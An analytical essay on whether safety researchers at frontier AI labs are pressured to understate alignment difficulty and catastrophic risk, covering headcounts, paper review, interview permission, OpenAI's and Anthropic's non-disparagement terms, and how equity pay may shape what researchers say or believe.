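# Are safety researchers at frontier AI labs pressured to understate alignment difficulty and catastrophic risk?

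## What is the claim, and what would count as pressure?

Frontier labs, or simply labs, are the few companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their safety researchers work to find, measure or reduce the dangers of AI systems. They test new models for dangerous abilities, study what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, and work on training methods meant to make models behave well. They also help write system cards and risk reports, in which a lab publishes its own assessment of a model's dangers and safeguards.

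Much of safety researchers' work concerns alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Social Europe's *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* defines a misaligned system as one that departs from the goals people set for it, or acts unethically or illegally. Alignment difficulty is how much work, time and new insight it would take to align AI systems more capable than people. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

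Someone who estimates these quantities while working for an AI company has a conflict of interest, meaning a personal stake that could influence their professional judgement, whether or not it does. The stake includes equity as well as salary, because labs also pay employees in company shares, which they come to own gradually on a vesting schedule. An employment or severance contract may also contain a non-disparagement clause, which forbids the signer from criticising the company.

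### Habryka's comment and the headcount

A recent comment on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the discussion of alignment takes place, expresses a strong form of the suspicion that this stake has coloured a whole field's outlook. In the thread under *Do not conquer what you cannot defend*, the commenter replies as the post's author, describes LessWrong as something he built, and answers a question about his work at Lightcone, the organisation behind the site. These details fit Oliver Habryka, who runs both.

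When a reader asked which people or forces threatened to take over the movement, Habryka answered that the field's sense of how hard alignment is, and of how well the work is going, is "really quite a lot downstream of the incentives frontier labs face". His reason was that more than half of the people in AI safety, weighted by talent, work at those labs. He would rather have seen several existing fields think about the problem on their own terms, or a safety field with its own journals, membership or courts.

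The essay above the thread, *Do not conquer what you cannot defend*, gives the background to his worry. It is about people who gather a movement around a good cause and then lose control of it. In one of its parables, a scientist founds a field, newcomers pour in, and careerists learn to publish flashy results on easier problems related to the hard ones. Twenty years later the hard problems are still unsolved. Nobody in the parable has to lie for this to happen. One reader doubted the mechanism, since groups that coordinate well are usually harder to take over, and conquerors have often won by playing divided opponents against each other. Habryka replied that AI safety is a loose movement that coordinates badly and follows moods and whoever has the most prestige.

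Another reader fairly complained that the answer was too vague to act on. Habryka gave no count and didn't explain how a lab's incentives would change a researcher's opinion. He also didn't say in which direction they would change it, though he presumably meant that the incentives make alignment look easier than it is.

"More than half" is his own estimate, and two headcounts allow a rough test of it. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists the organisations McAleese could find that do technical safety research and estimates the full-time staff of each. The active organisations had 620 people in total, including 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. These four labs therefore had 90 people, or about 15% of the total. Adding McAleese's separate list of people in policy, governance and advocacy lowers the labs' share to about 10%. The estimates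 are loose because he found organisations with an AI search tool, took staff numbers from their websites, and entered one organisation twice. A critic pointed out that he missed academics who do safety work without calling it that, and counting them would lower the labs' share further. But he may also have missed many people inside the labs whose teams don't have "safety" in their names.

The other count is much higher for the labs. The labs declined to give Olson figures for *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), so she turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had 373 people working on safety, 119 of them at Anthropic, out of more than 11,000 employees.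 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the total too low but offered no other number. The 373 would be about 41% of a combined group that included the 530 technical researchers on McAleese's list who work elsewhere. This comparison mixes definitions, because Glass.ai also counted security staff, temporary fellows and bug bounty hunters.

Neither count reaches half, but Habryka was weighting by talent. For the labs to hold half the field by that measure, one lab researcher would have to count for almost six outsiders on McAleese's figures, or 1.4 on the Glass.ai figure. A weight of 1.4 is easy to believe, given what labs pay and how many experienced safety researchers Anthropic in particular has hired, but a weight of six is hard to justify. "More than half" is therefore only a guess, though a defensible one if safety work is defined broadly.

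The share of safety researchers who work at labs also matters less than it first appears, because it measures how many people an incentive reaches but not how the incentive affects them. Labs that employed only 15% of researchers could still shape the field's views if they published the papers that everybody reads. Researchers could also, in principle, keep forming their own views even if labs employed 80% of them.

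### Difficulty and risk are different quantities

Habryka spoke of the difficulty of alignment, while the numbers newspapers report are usually probabilities of catastrophe. People often use the two interchangeably, and they should not.

The usual reference point for difficulty is a diagram by Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic. It is an axis with five marks: "trivial", "steam engine", "Apollo", "P vs. NP" and "impossible". At the trivial end, alignment takes little special effort. The steam engine stands for a problem that can be solved by trial and repair. Boilers exploded for many decades while safety valves, better materials and regular inspections gradually made them safe. The Apollo programme was vastly bigger, but a government willing to pay for enough engineers could complete it. P versus NP is the open mathematical question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem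 whose answer it can quickly check. Hiring ten thousand more mathematicians might not help, because solving it takes a new idea. The axis therefore roughly measures the amount of work needed up to Apollo, and beyond that how far the problem resists ordinary work.

Most people spread their probability along the scale of alignment difficulty rather than putting it all on one mark. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, has used the scale this way to argue in public that the problem remains hard. The scale also shows why a lab would care which levels of difficulty the field considers most likely. If alignment is a steam-engine problem, a lab can keep building and fix faults as they appear. If it resembles P versus NP, the sensible policy is to stop building more capable systems until someone finds the key idea, and a lab's business would not survive that policy in its present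 form.

The probability of catastrophe depends on difficulty and on much else. In symbols, with *d* standing for a level of difficulty:

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(*d*) × P(catastrophe given *d*)

The overall probability of catastrophe is calculated by multiplying the probability of each level of difficulty by the chance of catastrophe at that level, then adding up the results. The probability of each level is a judgement about the technical problem. The chance of catastrophe at that level is mostly a judgement about what people will do, such as whether companies will race each other, governments will step in, or anyone will notice a failure in time to correct it.

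Researchers who agree on how hard alignment is can still differ widely on the risk of catastrophe. In an invented example, two researchers both think alignment is 80% likely to be a steam-engine problem and 20% likely to be harder. One expects a reckless race and puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% in the easier case and 60% in the harder one, for a total of 20% (8% plus 12%). The other expects governments to intervene and puts the same chances at 2% and 15%, for a total of a little under 5%.

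An easy alignment problem would not guarantee a good outcome either. Engineers could learn from boilers that blew up, but developers might not get a second attempt with a system much more capable than they are. A company in a hurry can also skip work it knows how to do. In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) covers only the technical side of the problem but says the other aspects are crucially important too.

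A company that presents AI as extremely dangerous, and itself as the one that knows how to handle it, benefits when catastrophic risk looks high and alignment difficulty looks low. Its researchers could therefore face pressure to overstate the risk and understate the difficulty, so evidence of pressure on one doesn't settle the question for the other.

### Four routes to a low public number

Suppose that safety researchers at labs do give lower figures in public than people outside. At least four different things could bring that about.

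The company might order researchers to understate alignment difficulty or catastrophic risk. A contract might forbid criticism, researchers might need the communications department's approval for interviews, or a manager might cut a paragraph from a draft.

Researchers may also censor themselves without being ordered to, because they fear a cooler reception from colleagues, a lost promotion, or exclusion from interesting projects. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thinks self-censorship is more common than orders. In his account, labs discourage current staff from talking about their personal views on extinction mainly through cultural pressure, and sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic. This is one well-connected observer's impression, and he gives no figures, but the distinction he draws is the right one. Both orders and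 self-censorship create a reporting gap, a difference between what researchers privately think and what they say in public.

The researcher's private opinion might also change after joining, in which case the low public number is sincere. This belief shift can have a good cause, as when someone who works with the newest models every day learns that a danger was smaller than it looked from outside. It can also come from motivated reasoning, which is judging evidence more favorably when it supports a conclusion one has reason to want. The two feel much the same to the researcher, which makes belief shift the hardest of the four to judge.

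Finally, the difference may be a selection effect. People who think that building advanced AI is close to suicidal tend not to apply for jobs at companies that build it. If those who do apply were already more optimistic, the labs' staff will be more optimistic than outsiders even if nobody influenced their views.

Of these four, orders count as pressure, and so does self-censorship if the feared consequences are real or the company lets people believe they are. Selection does not count, although it can still mislead people who assume the labs' staff are a fair sample of informed opinion. A shift in belief counts to the extent that the stake, rather than evidence, caused it. Habryka's claim is compatible with any mixture of the four, including one in which every researcher says exactly what they think.

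Testimony from former employees needs the same sorting. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" (quoted in Mint). He was describing how hard it is to let values govern actions. His account may be accurate, but it is little evidence of whether his colleagues understated their risk estimates.

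### A worked example

Suppose someone had asked every relevant person, in private and in public, for the probability of an AI catastrophe. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Whose estimate | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders | 30% |
| People willing to join a lab, before they join | 20% |
| The same people after two years there, in private | 15% |
| The same people's public statements | 10% |

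Between outsiders and the labs' public voice lies a gap of 20 points, and it splits into parts:

(30 − 20) + (20 − 15) + (15 − 10) = 10 + 5 + 5

Selection accounts for 10 of the 20 points, belief shift for 5 and the reporting gap for 5. Employment therefore caused 10 points, but only 5 of those reflect views that researchers hold and don't state. A critic who blamed the whole gap on silenced employees would overstate that effect fourfold. The lab could correctly reply that the other 15 points reflect sincere views, but 5 of those arose because working there changed researchers' minds.

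To separate the effect of orders from that of self-censorship, one would have to change the rules and see how the public average changes. If the company dropped its restrictions on speech and the average rose from 10% to 12%, orders would account for 2 points of the 5-point gap and self-censorship for the other 3.

A real study could go wrong in several places, including the 5 points of belief shift. These count as an effect of employment only if the same people would have stayed at 20% in some other job. Suppose similar people who took university jobs instead drifted down to 17% over the same two years, because everyone had read the same encouraging papers. Then 3 of the 5 points would have happened anyway, and employment caused 7 points of the total gap.

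Departures can also be misleading. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, that nearly half of the staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within a few months. If the most worried people leave, the average level of concern among those who stay falls even though nobody has changed their mind. The example avoids this problem by following the same individuals rather than surveying whoever is on staff at the time.

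Silence can also have the same effect as a false statement. Suppose eight of ten researchers privately put the risk at 10% and the other two put it at 35%, for an average of 15%. If the two worried ones decline to give interviews and the other eight speak freely and truthfully, the public average is 10%, which is the same 5-point reporting gap as in the table.

### Opposite signs, and the question of accuracy

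Each part of the gap could go in the opposite direction. Safety researchers at labs might have been more worried than most outsiders before they joined, since worry is a good reason to choose that work. They may seem pessimistic compared with computer scientists in general, but optimistic compared with the staff of an independent alignment charity. Working with unreleased models for two years might frighten someone as easily as reassure them. And public statements could express more alarm than people privately feel if alarm brought in money, attention or convenient laws. Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, raises this possibility in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. He thinks many of the views about AI safety are sincere, but he also sees companies whose lead is vulnerable to cheaper open-weight models, which customers can run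 on their own machines. Safety rules that slowed such rivals down would benefit the labs considerably.

The effect of who chooses to join a lab can cancel out the effect of working there. Suppose the invented figures were instead 20% for outsiders, 30% for people willing to join, 25% for the same people after two years, and 20% for their public statements. Insiders and outsiders would then agree in public, even though employment had lowered what insiders say by 10 points. So neither a large difference between the two groups in a survey nor the lack of one would show whether labs pressure their researchers.

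A low risk estimate may also be correct. Some people the labs don't pay also give low estimates. The writer in Social Europe, a critic of the labs, sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if companies train and monitor them better. Habryka wanted outside fields to work on the problem because they would be harder to capture, but he conceded that they would probably reason worse about it and have less suitable tools.

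"Understate" therefore has two meanings. A person can state less than they believe or less than is true, and can do either without the other. Nobody can yet check an estimate of catastrophic risk against the outcome, so in practice only the first kind of understatement can be investigated. If a perfectly informed judge would put the risk in the original example at 12%, the researchers' public 10% is more accurate than the 15% they privately believe, and far more accurate than the outsiders' 30%, but the researchers are still understating their own estimate.

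## What may an employed researcher say in public, and who decides?

Safety researchers at frontier labs meet their company's speech rules in a fairly fixed order. They sign a confidentiality agreement when they take the job, submit their first paper for review, may need permission for their first interview, and may be given exit documents when they leave. Different people enforce each of these rules. A researcher who breaks one may lose only the next podcast appearance, but some people leaving OpenAI before May 2024 risked losing up to several million dollars. The terms described below affect the evidence researchers can give for their estimates of catastrophic risk, the tone they use, and what they say about their employer, but none specifies what probability they should state.

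### Confidentiality terms

Almost every technology company has its staff sign confidentiality terms covering unpublished information, including training methods, unreleased models, internal test results and business plans. The company's lawyers and security staff enforce the terms, and a breach can lead to dismissal and a lawsuit. Whistleblower laws override the terms for some reports to authorities, but that doesn't by itself allow staff to tell the public.

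Confidentiality rules don't generally cover opinions. A researcher can say "I think there is a 20% chance that this ends in catastrophe" without revealing a secret. But the reason for that estimate is often a test on a model that nobody outside the lab has seen, which the researcher isn't allowed to describe. In principle, this restriction applies equally to reassuring and alarming evidence. In practice, the company controls publication, so it can choose to release a reassuring result, while a researcher who finds an alarming one can't release it without permission.

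The company also decides, at least at first, what counts as confidential. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on aligning very capable future systems, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He later said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI has said that the security concerns he raised inside the company did not lead to his dismissal. The public can't determine which account is right, but either one would probably make a colleague hesitate to ask someone outside the company to read a draft.

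### Review of papers

Before a lab publishes a paper, managers and often lawyers check it for trade secrets and legal problems, and sometimes they comment on its tone. A researcher who published without approval would risk dismissal. Reviewers can also block a paper they dislike by leaving it in the queue until its author rewrites it or gives up.

The best-documented case of reviewers changing a paper's tone is at Google. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had added a "sensitive topics" review to its usual checks that year. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before they took up subjects such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. In at least three cases, according to Reuters, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. A senior manager told researchers writing a paper on recommendation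 systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone". Earlier that month Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, had left in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation and that the paper ignored relevant research.

That is an order to understate, or close to one. But it concerned harms from existing products and came well before the labs began to publish regularly on catastrophic risk. It shows that a company that owns a frontier lab has been willing to edit the tone of research, but not whether anyone there has edited an estimate of alignment difficulty.

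Google DeepMind's later restrictions had a more commercial purpose. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, from interviews with current and former researchers, that the lab had made its vetting stricter and held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Some of the researchers said the lab had also blocked a paper that compared its Gemini model unfavorably with OpenAI's GPT-4, and another that revealed vulnerabilities in ChatGPT. A person close to the lab denied that it blocks papers on security vulnerabilities. If the researchers were right about the ChatGPT paper, the reviewers protected their own product and also withheld bad news about a rival to avoid a quarrel.

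Reviews of this kind can mislead readers even when every author is honest. Suppose a lab runs ten studies of a method for keeping models under control, and the method works in six and fails in four. If reviewers approve all six successes but only two of the failures, readers see success in six of eight studies, or 75%, when the true rate is 60%. Alignment then looks easier than it would if all ten studies were published.

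Commercial secrecy could also have the opposite effect and make alignment look harder than it is. Methods that make a model follow instructions are worth money, so a lab may prefer to keep its successes secret. If the reviewers released all four failures and only three of the six successes, readers would see a success rate of 3 out of 7, about 43%. Someone would need a list of the papers that reviewers stopped to know which effect is more common.

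A dispute at OpenAI raised the same issue in economics. Wired reported in December 2025 that Tom Cunningham, an economist on the company's research staff, had left that September. In a parting message to colleagues, he described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. Other people told Wired that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish findings about economic harm, such as lost jobs. OpenAI said that its economic research was rigorous and had widened in scope. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, argued in an internal message that a company that releases AI should help solve the problems it causes as well as publish research on them.

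Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can hire more economists and also become choosier about which of their findings it publishes. But Cunningham's complaint concerned jobs, so it's only indirect evidence about papers on loss of control. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for very powerful AI, came closer to the subject when he left in October 2024. He wrote that so many people now reviewed the company's output from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on everything he thought important. He also called some limits on publishing reasonable.

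### Permission for interviews

Most people will never read a safety paper. If they hear from a lab's researchers at all, it will be in an interview or on a podcast. An argument on LessWrong includes an unusually frank description of how staff get permission for these appearances. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025), Bagiński and Buteau urged lab employees who think the race to build ever more capable AI is unacceptably dangerous, and who would prefer a ban, to say so publicly.

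A Google DeepMind employee replied that he would not. Others in the thread call him Neel, and he mentions a recent appearance on the 80,000 Hours podcast. These details fit Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. His main opponent is almost certainly Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Another commenter calls this opponent Nate, and he had written a book in favour of a global ban.

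In the comments under *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Nanda wrote that a large company lets employees speak on the record if it trusts them not to say something a journalist could turn into a damaging headline. They may hold alarming opinions as long as they are careful not to express them when speaking on the record. A researcher can also reduce the chance of a hostile article by saying "self exfiltration" instead of "escape the data center", which means the same thing. Nanda added that public opinion had moved enough for people at his lab to say a fair amount about the risks being real.

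According to Nanda, communications staff enforce the arrangement. They often require the right to edit a podcast, and the host has reason to agree because he'll want other guests from the same lab. Nanda called dealing with communications staff a repeated game, in which an employee who causes a mess stops getting permission and so has little to gain from one blunt remark. He considered speaking to the media without permission a much bigger offence than a provocative tweet that goes viral. He could imagine a company firing someone who repeatedly defied instructions by going on prominent podcasts to express inflammatory opinions, but he wasn't sure it would happen even then. He was describing his understanding of big companies in general, and he quoted no written policy.

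If he's right, the arrangement also means the public will hear most often from the researchers the communications department has learned to trust.

Nanda advised audiences to assume that anybody who represents a large company, including him, "will not be fully speaking their mind". He tries to say only true things and avoids topics on which he can't say anything worthwhile, so someone who took his 80,000 Hours interview for his complete opinion might draw wrong conclusions. He considered this a real drawback but thought it worth accepting.

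Soares objected that this harms the public. He thought most people who listen to interviews about alignment hear "lots of cheerful optimism" and none of the horror that a more than 5% chance of destroying humanity's future ought to cause. He also rejected the comparison with an employee who keeps bringing up unrelated politics, because companies use alignment research to justify continuing their risky work, so an alignment researcher who appears relaxed helps them do so. He wanted researchers who think stopping would be better to mention it briefly, in a friendly tone, before moving on to the technical matter, not to denounce the industry for two hours. If a lab stopped allowing that, he thought they should consider leaving and tell the public why.

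Nanda answered that this was how a large and somewhat cautious company normally behaves, and that it was weak evidence of whether the company makes unsafe decisions. The people who approve interviews are asked to protect its image, not to judge what the world needs to hear about AI, and the senior managers who could make an exception are busy. He expected to do more good through his research and his influence on specific decisions inside the lab, and few safety researchers give interviews anyway. Soares accepted that Google might issue a first warning out of bureaucratic habit. He suggested the researcher contest it, so that somebody senior would have to decide.

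Nanda was mostly asking whether the company behaves reasonably, while Soares was mostly asking whether listeners end up with a false picture. Both can be right, because a normal practice can still mislead people. Nanda conceded more than he disputed on the point that matters here.

His advice to discount what company speakers say is also hard to follow. A listener who knows that some researchers leave out their worst fears still can't tell whether a researcher who sounds calm is one of them. Raising every researcher's risk estimate by the same amount would be unfair to those who meant what they said.

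Nanda seems to be a mixed case. He doesn't want to campaign for a ban because he thinks it politically hopeless, and he doesn't think alignment is so hard that every plan within current methods must fail. He reminded his critics that people may also stay silent because they disagree. So his refusal to call for a ban does not show that he secretly wants one. His remarks about steering around topics are better evidence of a reporting gap, because he describes it first-hand and gains nothing from admitting it, though they don't show how large the gap is.

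Researchers worry about more than losing permission. Nanda feared that public trouble would lead senior managers to see safety researchers as "radical troublemakers" and listen to them less, and he was sure this had already happened to some extent. That would penalize colleagues who had said nothing. Another commenter in the thread, who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, remembered "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, especially at OpenAI. Looking back, he could often find no concrete reason for his fear. At one point he hardly cared whether he stayed at OpenAI, but was still scared of making people angry enough to fire him. Relaxing every written rule might do little to reduce this kind of self-censorship.

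### Before a share listing

A company that plans to sell shares to the public has a further legal reason to limit interviews. US securities law forbids it to offer the shares before it files a registration statement, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) interprets "offer" to include publicity that stirs up interest in the shares. If the company breaks this rule, the SEC can delay the listing, and buyers may be able to demand their money back. When Playboy printed an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's listing in 2004, Google had to include the text in its prospectus.

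An exception lets a company new to the stock market keep releasing the kind of factual business information it regularly released before. A researcher's forecast of what AI will do in three years doesn't fit that description well. The rule targets sales talk, so it should restrain boasts about the next model more than warnings about it. A cautious legal department might still find it simpler to ban all unscripted interviews.

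It is still unclear whether this happened to safety researchers at Anthropic in 2026. A legal reason to restrict interviews does not show that the company restricted them, and a researcher who said little that year could have done so for any of the other reasons described here.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Exit agreements carried the heaviest penalty. On 17 May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on the agreement that OpenAI gave departing employees. According to the passage that Willison (2024) quotes, it barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

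Companies commonly offer extra money to people who sign such a promise. OpenAI instead made signing a condition of keeping vested equity, and its shares often made up most of what an employee expected to earn. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised a day later. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so over a refusal to sign, and that he hadn't known about the provision.

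Piper then obtained more of the paperwork. Her second report, which North County Cruisers reposted in full, quotes a termination letter that gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested units. Kwon, who had signed the letter, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. The founding documents of the holding company that manages the equity gave OpenAI broad power to cancel it or block its sale. Altman's signature on them is dated 10 April 2023, which makes his explanation harder to accept, though it doesn't prove that he had read the clauses.

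The process also put people under pressure, and most gave in. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days. One former employee asked for another week to study them, but a company representative insisted on the deadline. Another asked for two weeks and was warned that not signing "could impact your equity".

One departing employee who instead hired a lawyer received a different threat. OpenAI is a private company, so its staff can't sell their shares on a stock exchange and depend on occasional sales organised by the company, known as tender offers. The new documents barred him from future tender offers unless he signed. He would have kept his shares but had no practical way to sell them, and Altman's statement that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity would still have been literally true.

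OpenAI gave up most of this within a week of the first report. It told former employees on 23 May 2024 that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI had released a majority of them from the clauses. OpenAI also promised to remove the clause from its standard exit papers. The statement that Quartz printed made one exception, for agreements in which the promise not to criticise was mutual. OpenAI made no promise about tender offers, saying only that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price and that it didn't expect this to change.

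The secrecy made it hard to check which former employees were free to criticise OpenAI. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, which appeared soon afterwards, estimated that hundreds had been unable to do so, and noted that few had publicly confirmed their release. It invited those under no such obligation to say so openly. Anyone still bound by the agreement couldn't admit it, so only an explicit statement that someone was free carried any information.

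These agreements explain the silence of former staff before May 2024 much better than that of current staff. Many people still working at OpenAI didn't know about the clause, so it can't have made them cautious. It may have affected them indirectly, because they and the public heard less from those who had left unhappy. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left without signing, was one of the few who could speak.

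A promise not to disparage a company also restricts some statements about AI risk more than others. "I put the risk of catastrophe at 30%" doesn't obviously disparage anyone, while "OpenAI's plan for aligning its next models will not work" plainly disparages OpenAI. The promise therefore most directly restricts judgements of how well a particular lab's work is going, which are a large part of what outsiders need to know about alignment difficulty. But with millions of dollars at stake and no end date, a careful person might well avoid both statements.

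### Anthropic's severance terms

Anthropic had secret non-disparagement agreements too, though less money was involved. Habryka said publicly in mid-2024 that he knew of employees whom the company had asked to sign one and keep it secret. Nanda confirmed in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he was one of them. He had left in mid-2022 after six months at Anthropic and received a cash payment under a separation agreement. He had no equity at stake. Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer for him, and he negotiated changes to other parts of the agreement but not to the non-disparagement clause. In hindsight, he thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak and hadn't seriously considered refusing to sign.

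In the wording he published, each side promised not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other. Because of the "or", the clause covers true criticism too. It made exceptions for whistleblowing under British employment law and for reports to the police or regulators. A separate clause required both sides to keep the terms and existence of the agreement confidential.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied for the company in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies* that it had never tied such terms to vested equity. McCandlish said Anthropic had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had been removing them since 1 June because they conflicted with its mission. People who had signed were free to say that they had, McCandlish added, and Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone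 who wanted to raise safety concerns. McCandlish posted from a new, unverified account, but another commenter noted that Jack Clark, also a co-founder, had confirmed the statement as Anthropic's position.

McCandlish also expressed regret that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether a signer could mention them. Habryka called this a lie. Nanda's agreement was clear on this point, since it listed its own existence among the things to keep secret. In a second comment, McCandlish indirectly admitted that Anthropic had offered a confidential agreement of this kind, saying the company wasn't claiming it never had.

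Anthropic's terms put less pressure on people to sign than OpenAI's did. Someone who refused gave up severance money they didn't yet own, while OpenAI threatened shares that people had already earned. But Anthropic's first concession was narrower than OpenAI's, because it covered only safety concerns. When Nanda asked whether the company would still enforce the promise on other subjects, it released him personally from the whole agreement. OpenAI's concession excluded mutual clauses like his.

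Once he was free to speak, Nanda said that he was broadly a fan of Anthropic and would seriously consider going back. His main criticism was that the company might be too willing to advance AI capabilities and worsen the race, without explaining its reasons clearly enough in public. In his case the clause had apparently hidden a moderate opinion, although someone who might want to return to a former employer has some reason to stay polite. McCandlish did not say how many others had signed.

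## Does holding shares in the company bend a researcher's judgement?

Nanda had no Anthropic shares to lose when he signed his severance agreement, but nearly everyone who works there now has some. Holding shares could make a researcher keep quiet about a worry, which would widen the reporting gap, or find the worry less convincing, which would be a belief shift. It is fairly easy to estimate what a researcher could lose by speaking up, but the effect on belief is much harder to detect and may matter more.

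### How equity pay works

Young companies are short of cash, so they often pay staff partly in equity. A stock option lets an employee buy a share later at a price the company sets when it grants the option. If that price is $3 and the share is later worth $83, the employee gains $80 by using the option. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share once they meet certain conditions.

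The main condition for earning shares is usually to keep working at the company. Under a common schedule, a grant vests over four years, with nothing in the first year and a small part every month or quarter after that. People who leave normally keep what has vested and lose the rest. OpenAI's old exit paperwork was unusual because it put the vested part at risk too.

In 2025, while still a private company, Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares of current and former staff with at least two years' service, up to $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Those who accepted still had a financial stake in the company, because they kept at least 80% of their shares and had few other ways to sell them.

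### What Anthropic's staff own

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an initial sale at $83 each. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) put the combined stake of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, which averages about $44 million per employee. The prospectus lists 1.77 billion shares under options and 1.03 billion under stock units, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) explains, and the total values them all at $83 each. It excludes Anthropic's seven founders, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026). Each founder owned a further $19–20 billion.

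The average is still rough. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026) points out that the calculation doesn't subtract the price employees must pay to use their options, though at $2.91 a share this would take off only about $5 billion. The calculation also leaves out any shares staff already owned outright, and it may include options held by people who have left.

Most employees have much less than $44 million, because the early hires own so much. An employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would on average have about $66 million once they vest, according to Weinberg in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimates that 600 employees hold more than $100 million, up to 2,800 more than $10 million and about 5,100 more than $1 million (International Business Times Australia,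 *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*). If those estimates are right, the median employee has a little over $10 million. The estimates come from a model, since the prospectus doesn't list individual holdings. The prospectus also doesn't give separate figures for safety researchers, though those who joined in the first few years probably hold well above the median.

The share price later fell to $73.85 on 25 November, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path. Should Investors Be Concerned?* (2026), and had climbed to $126 by 4 December, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%*. In those nine days, the average stake rose in value from about $39 million to about $67 million.

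Anthropic staff can sell their shares only in stages. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, and can sell up to another 35% after Anthropic reports its 2026 results. The limits on ordinary staff end by 17 May 2027, according to *Anthropic IPO* (Bercea, 2026), but the founders may have to wait until November 2027 to sell most of their shares. Many employees must also schedule their sales in advance, because they may know things the market doesn't. These restrictions make it hard for a researcher to sell before publishing a warning.

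### What a warning costs

Suppose an Anthropic researcher with the average $44 million in shares says publicly that the company's plan for aligning its next models will not work, and the share price falls by 0.01% as a result. The researcher would lose $4,400, and the company, worth $1.5 trillion, would lose about $150 million in value, which is a lot for one remark.

Ordinary news costs shareholders far more than the imagined warning would. The German market report *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) describes the price dropping from $125.25 to $115.11 overnight on 3–4 December, after a report that OpenAI was missing its revenue target. The drop cost the average employee more than $5 million on paper, over a thousand times as much as the warning.

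Losing the job would cost a researcher much more than the fall in the share price. At the end of September, Anthropic's options carried $119 billion in paper gains, of which $73 billion had vested. The stock units had not yet met their service condition when the shares were listed. Counting both options and stock units, roughly 60% of the staff's equity was still unvested. A researcher with $44 million in equity, unvested in the same proportion, would forfeit about $26 million by leaving.

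The expected cost of a warning, leaving salary aside, is therefore:

Cost = (*f* × *H*) + (*p* × *u* × *H*)

Here *H* is the value of the researcher's holding, *f* is the fraction by which the warning lowers the share price, *u* is the fraction of the holding that has not vested, and *p* is the added chance of losing the job. If *p* is one percentage point, the researcher's expected loss is $4,400 from the lower share price and $264,000 from forfeiting unvested shares. The two amounts are equal when *p* = *f* ÷ *u*, which is about 1 in 6,000 regardless of the size of the holding. Unless researchers are almost certain that a warning won't endanger their jobs, their expected financial loss from speaking publicly comes mainly from the risk of losing the job.

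The penalty also varies with length of service. Someone whose shares have all vested would lose only salary and future grants, while a recent hire could lose nearly all their shares as well. The listing may even have eased the pressure on some early staff, because selling 10% of an average holding on the first day would have brought in over $4 million before tax, enough for many people to stop worrying about their next job.

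A little evidence suggests that unvested shares keep people from leaving. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* reports that Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, said Anthropic had lost very few employees and that staff understood what they might give up by leaving. But people also stay in jobs because they like them, and some leave regardless. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before the listing.

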